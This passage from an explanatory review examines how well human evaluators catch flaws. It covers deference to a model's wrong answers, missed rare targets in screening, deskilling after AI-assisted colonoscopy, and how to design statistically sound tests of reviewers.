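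After the discussion, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. The odds they gave to the model's original answer typically rose by a factor of 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. The half of participants who had first read the model's arguments for both options moved less towards its answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher.

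The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, first alone, then after reading a model's answer, and finally after about 20 minutes of online research. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This was true even of a later group paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even if its conclusion was wrong.

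Half of the freelancers also received a model-written list of questions to research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would have been right 75% of the time but would have caught none of the wrong ones.

Ten more people did the research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored higher than all 106 freelancers. Deference might therefore make detection depend less on skill, because people who follow the same adviser get similar results whatever their own ability. This group is too small to establish that, and its members were not randomly assigned.

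### How rare the flaws are

In many real checking tasks, very few items are flawed. Psychologists have studied visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in X-rays of luggage, and found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In some experiments, the share missed rose from about 10% to between 30% and 40% when only the frequency of targets changed.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1% to 30% of the displays contained a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations stricter (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

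If an evaluator with a d′ of 2 adopts a stricter criterion for flagging flaws, cutting false alarms from 20% to 5%, the share of missed flaws rises from 12% to 36%.

The criterion shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The shift did not differ significantly between novices and professionals. The average shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

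*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a field study of breast cancer screening, found a similar effect among specialists. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the images the radiologists read during that period showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists examined all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

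| | Ordinary work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in ordinary work. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. But the settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. A stricter criterion may also not fully explain the misses. The rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory, although with so few images the difference could be due to chance.

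Attention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which a change of criterion would not fix.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly loosened the criterion.

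An experiment in which many of the items are flawed may therefore overstate how many flaws the same people would catch in ordinary work.

### Time to look

More time helps only if the evaluator uses it to find new evidence. Chess players with more than ten seconds left gained little from extra time. When Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly, it did not help them find rare targets. Caruso and colleagues likewise found no significant link between time limits and either criterion or sensitivity, though experiments with short limits may also have used simpler displays.

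The freelancers' 20 minutes of research helped mainly where the model was already right. Recchia and colleagues later allowed people to take longer than 20 minutes, but few did. A proper test of the effect of time would randomly assign people different time limits, such as two, ten or thirty minutes, to review the same code changes or proofs. Studies of visual searches that last a few seconds are a poor substitute, because a code reviewer with more time can run the program or look up how a function works.

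### Working with an automated aid

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find *adenomas*, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This share is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed.

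AI software often helps doctors find adenomas during colonoscopy, but studies differ on which doctors it helps most. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with the software and 46.6% without it. The improvement was significant for doctors with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies but not for those with fewer.

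Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found the reverse in Norway. The share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among less experienced doctors but did not rise among experienced ones. An aid can therefore change the slope of a detection curve as well as its height, and it is hard to predict whether the slope will rise or fall.

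People may also trust an aid too much. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that users of imperfect aids miss problems the aid fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts did this too, and training did not prevent it.

Gan and Gan propose a way to measure how much this costs. If a person and an automated checker have independent evidence and combine it perfectly, the squares of their d′ values add. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of flaws alone at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.645, and the checker has a d′ of 2.5. Together they should reach

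√(1.645² + 2.5²) ≈ 2.99,

and catch 91% of flaws. If the reviewer always accepts the checker's verdict, they will catch only 80%. A shortfall from 91% can mean that the reviewer defers too much, or that the two sources of evidence overlap. The calculation works best if the checker gives a graded score, since a simple pass or fail discards information.

### Losing practice

Regular use of an aid could also change how well people detect flaws without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

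The same 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years of experience, performed both sets of examinations. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in patient mix as possible explanations for the result. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so adjustment could not fully remove differences between patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

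Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something after 28 years of practice. They may have searched less actively out of habit, or made less effort on days when the software was off.

The Norwegian trial supports a temporary effect. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced doctors showed no significant change either, though some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days during the period when their unaided work was measured,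 whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also considers the long-term evidence reassuring. In that study, unaided detection did not decline over three years. But doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a decline.

Gan and Gan explain why an organisation might let its staff's skills decline even if it anticipates the decline. In their mathematical model, people lose skill without practice or training, both of which cost money. When an automated checker is very good, additional human skill prevents few further errors, so an organisation that minimises its total expected cost will pay for less of it. The table shows their example at a false-alarm rate of 5%. These results depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, and are not measurements.

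| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Hit rate with the checker | When the checker first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The formula for combining evidence shows the incentive. Raising the staff's skill from the level in the bottom row to the level in the top row would increase the hit rate from 53% to 87% with the weak checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the strong one.

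Over a long period, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors on average (8.8%) than the one with the weak checker (15.0%). It is weakest at the start of a failure, before new training takes effect. Its staff could partly compensate by accepting more false alarms when the checker fails. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

The model assumes that human and automated evidence are independent and that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. A software update that disabled the checker and introduced bugs would make the weakness more harmful. But if regular exercises with planted errors preserved skill with little effort, as they might, the problem would be small.

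### A test protocol

Gan and Gan recommend testing people on cases they have not seen before, after someone else has independently established which are flawed. Researchers can plant flaws where natural ones are too rare, but the results then apply only to the kinds planted. The test must include sound cases and record false alarms. To find out what an aid contributes, researchers should test the same people with and without it.

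The experiments above suggest several other conditions to fix and report:

- the exact question, and whether it names the types of flaw to look for
- whether evaluators know the author's conclusion or anyone else's opinion
- the share of items that are flawed, and any feedback during the test
- the time allowed, and the time people actually took
- the aids available during the test and in the months before it

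The share of flawed items is the hardest to make realistic. If 1% of items are flawed, a test with 100 flawed items needs 9,900 sound ones. Inserting test cases into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the work already contains the sound items. Otherwise, researchers can ask evaluators to rate how suspicious each item is, then calculate the hit rate at several false-alarm rates.

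The number of items determines how small a difference the test can detect. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the standard error of d′ is approximately

√( H(1 − H) / (n₁h²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂f²) ),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flawed and sound items, and h and f are the heights of the standard normal curve at z(H) and z(F). With 100 items of each kind, a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the two terms are about 0.016 and 0.045. The standard error is therefore about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound items, because an evaluator with a low false-alarm rate wrongly flags only about five of them.

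The next table uses this formula to compare two evaluators, one with a hit rate of 50%. It shows how much better the other must be for the test to have about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The last column converts this gap into rating points, using the earlier illustrative assumption that d′ rises by 1 for every 400 points.

| Flawed and sound items each | Standard error of d′ | Difference in d′ needed | Better evaluator's hit rate | Rating points |
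|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 84% | 400 |
| 100 and 400 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 75% | 270 |
| 400 and 400 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 69% | 200 |
| 1,500 and 1,500 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 60% | 100 |

A test with 100 items of each kind can separate a beginner from a strong club player, but not two players 100 points apart. Few people would judge the 3,000 items needed for this, so measuring small differences requires pooling judgments from many people of similar skill. The formula then somewhat overstates the test's precision, because judgments by the same person or of the same flaw are not independent.
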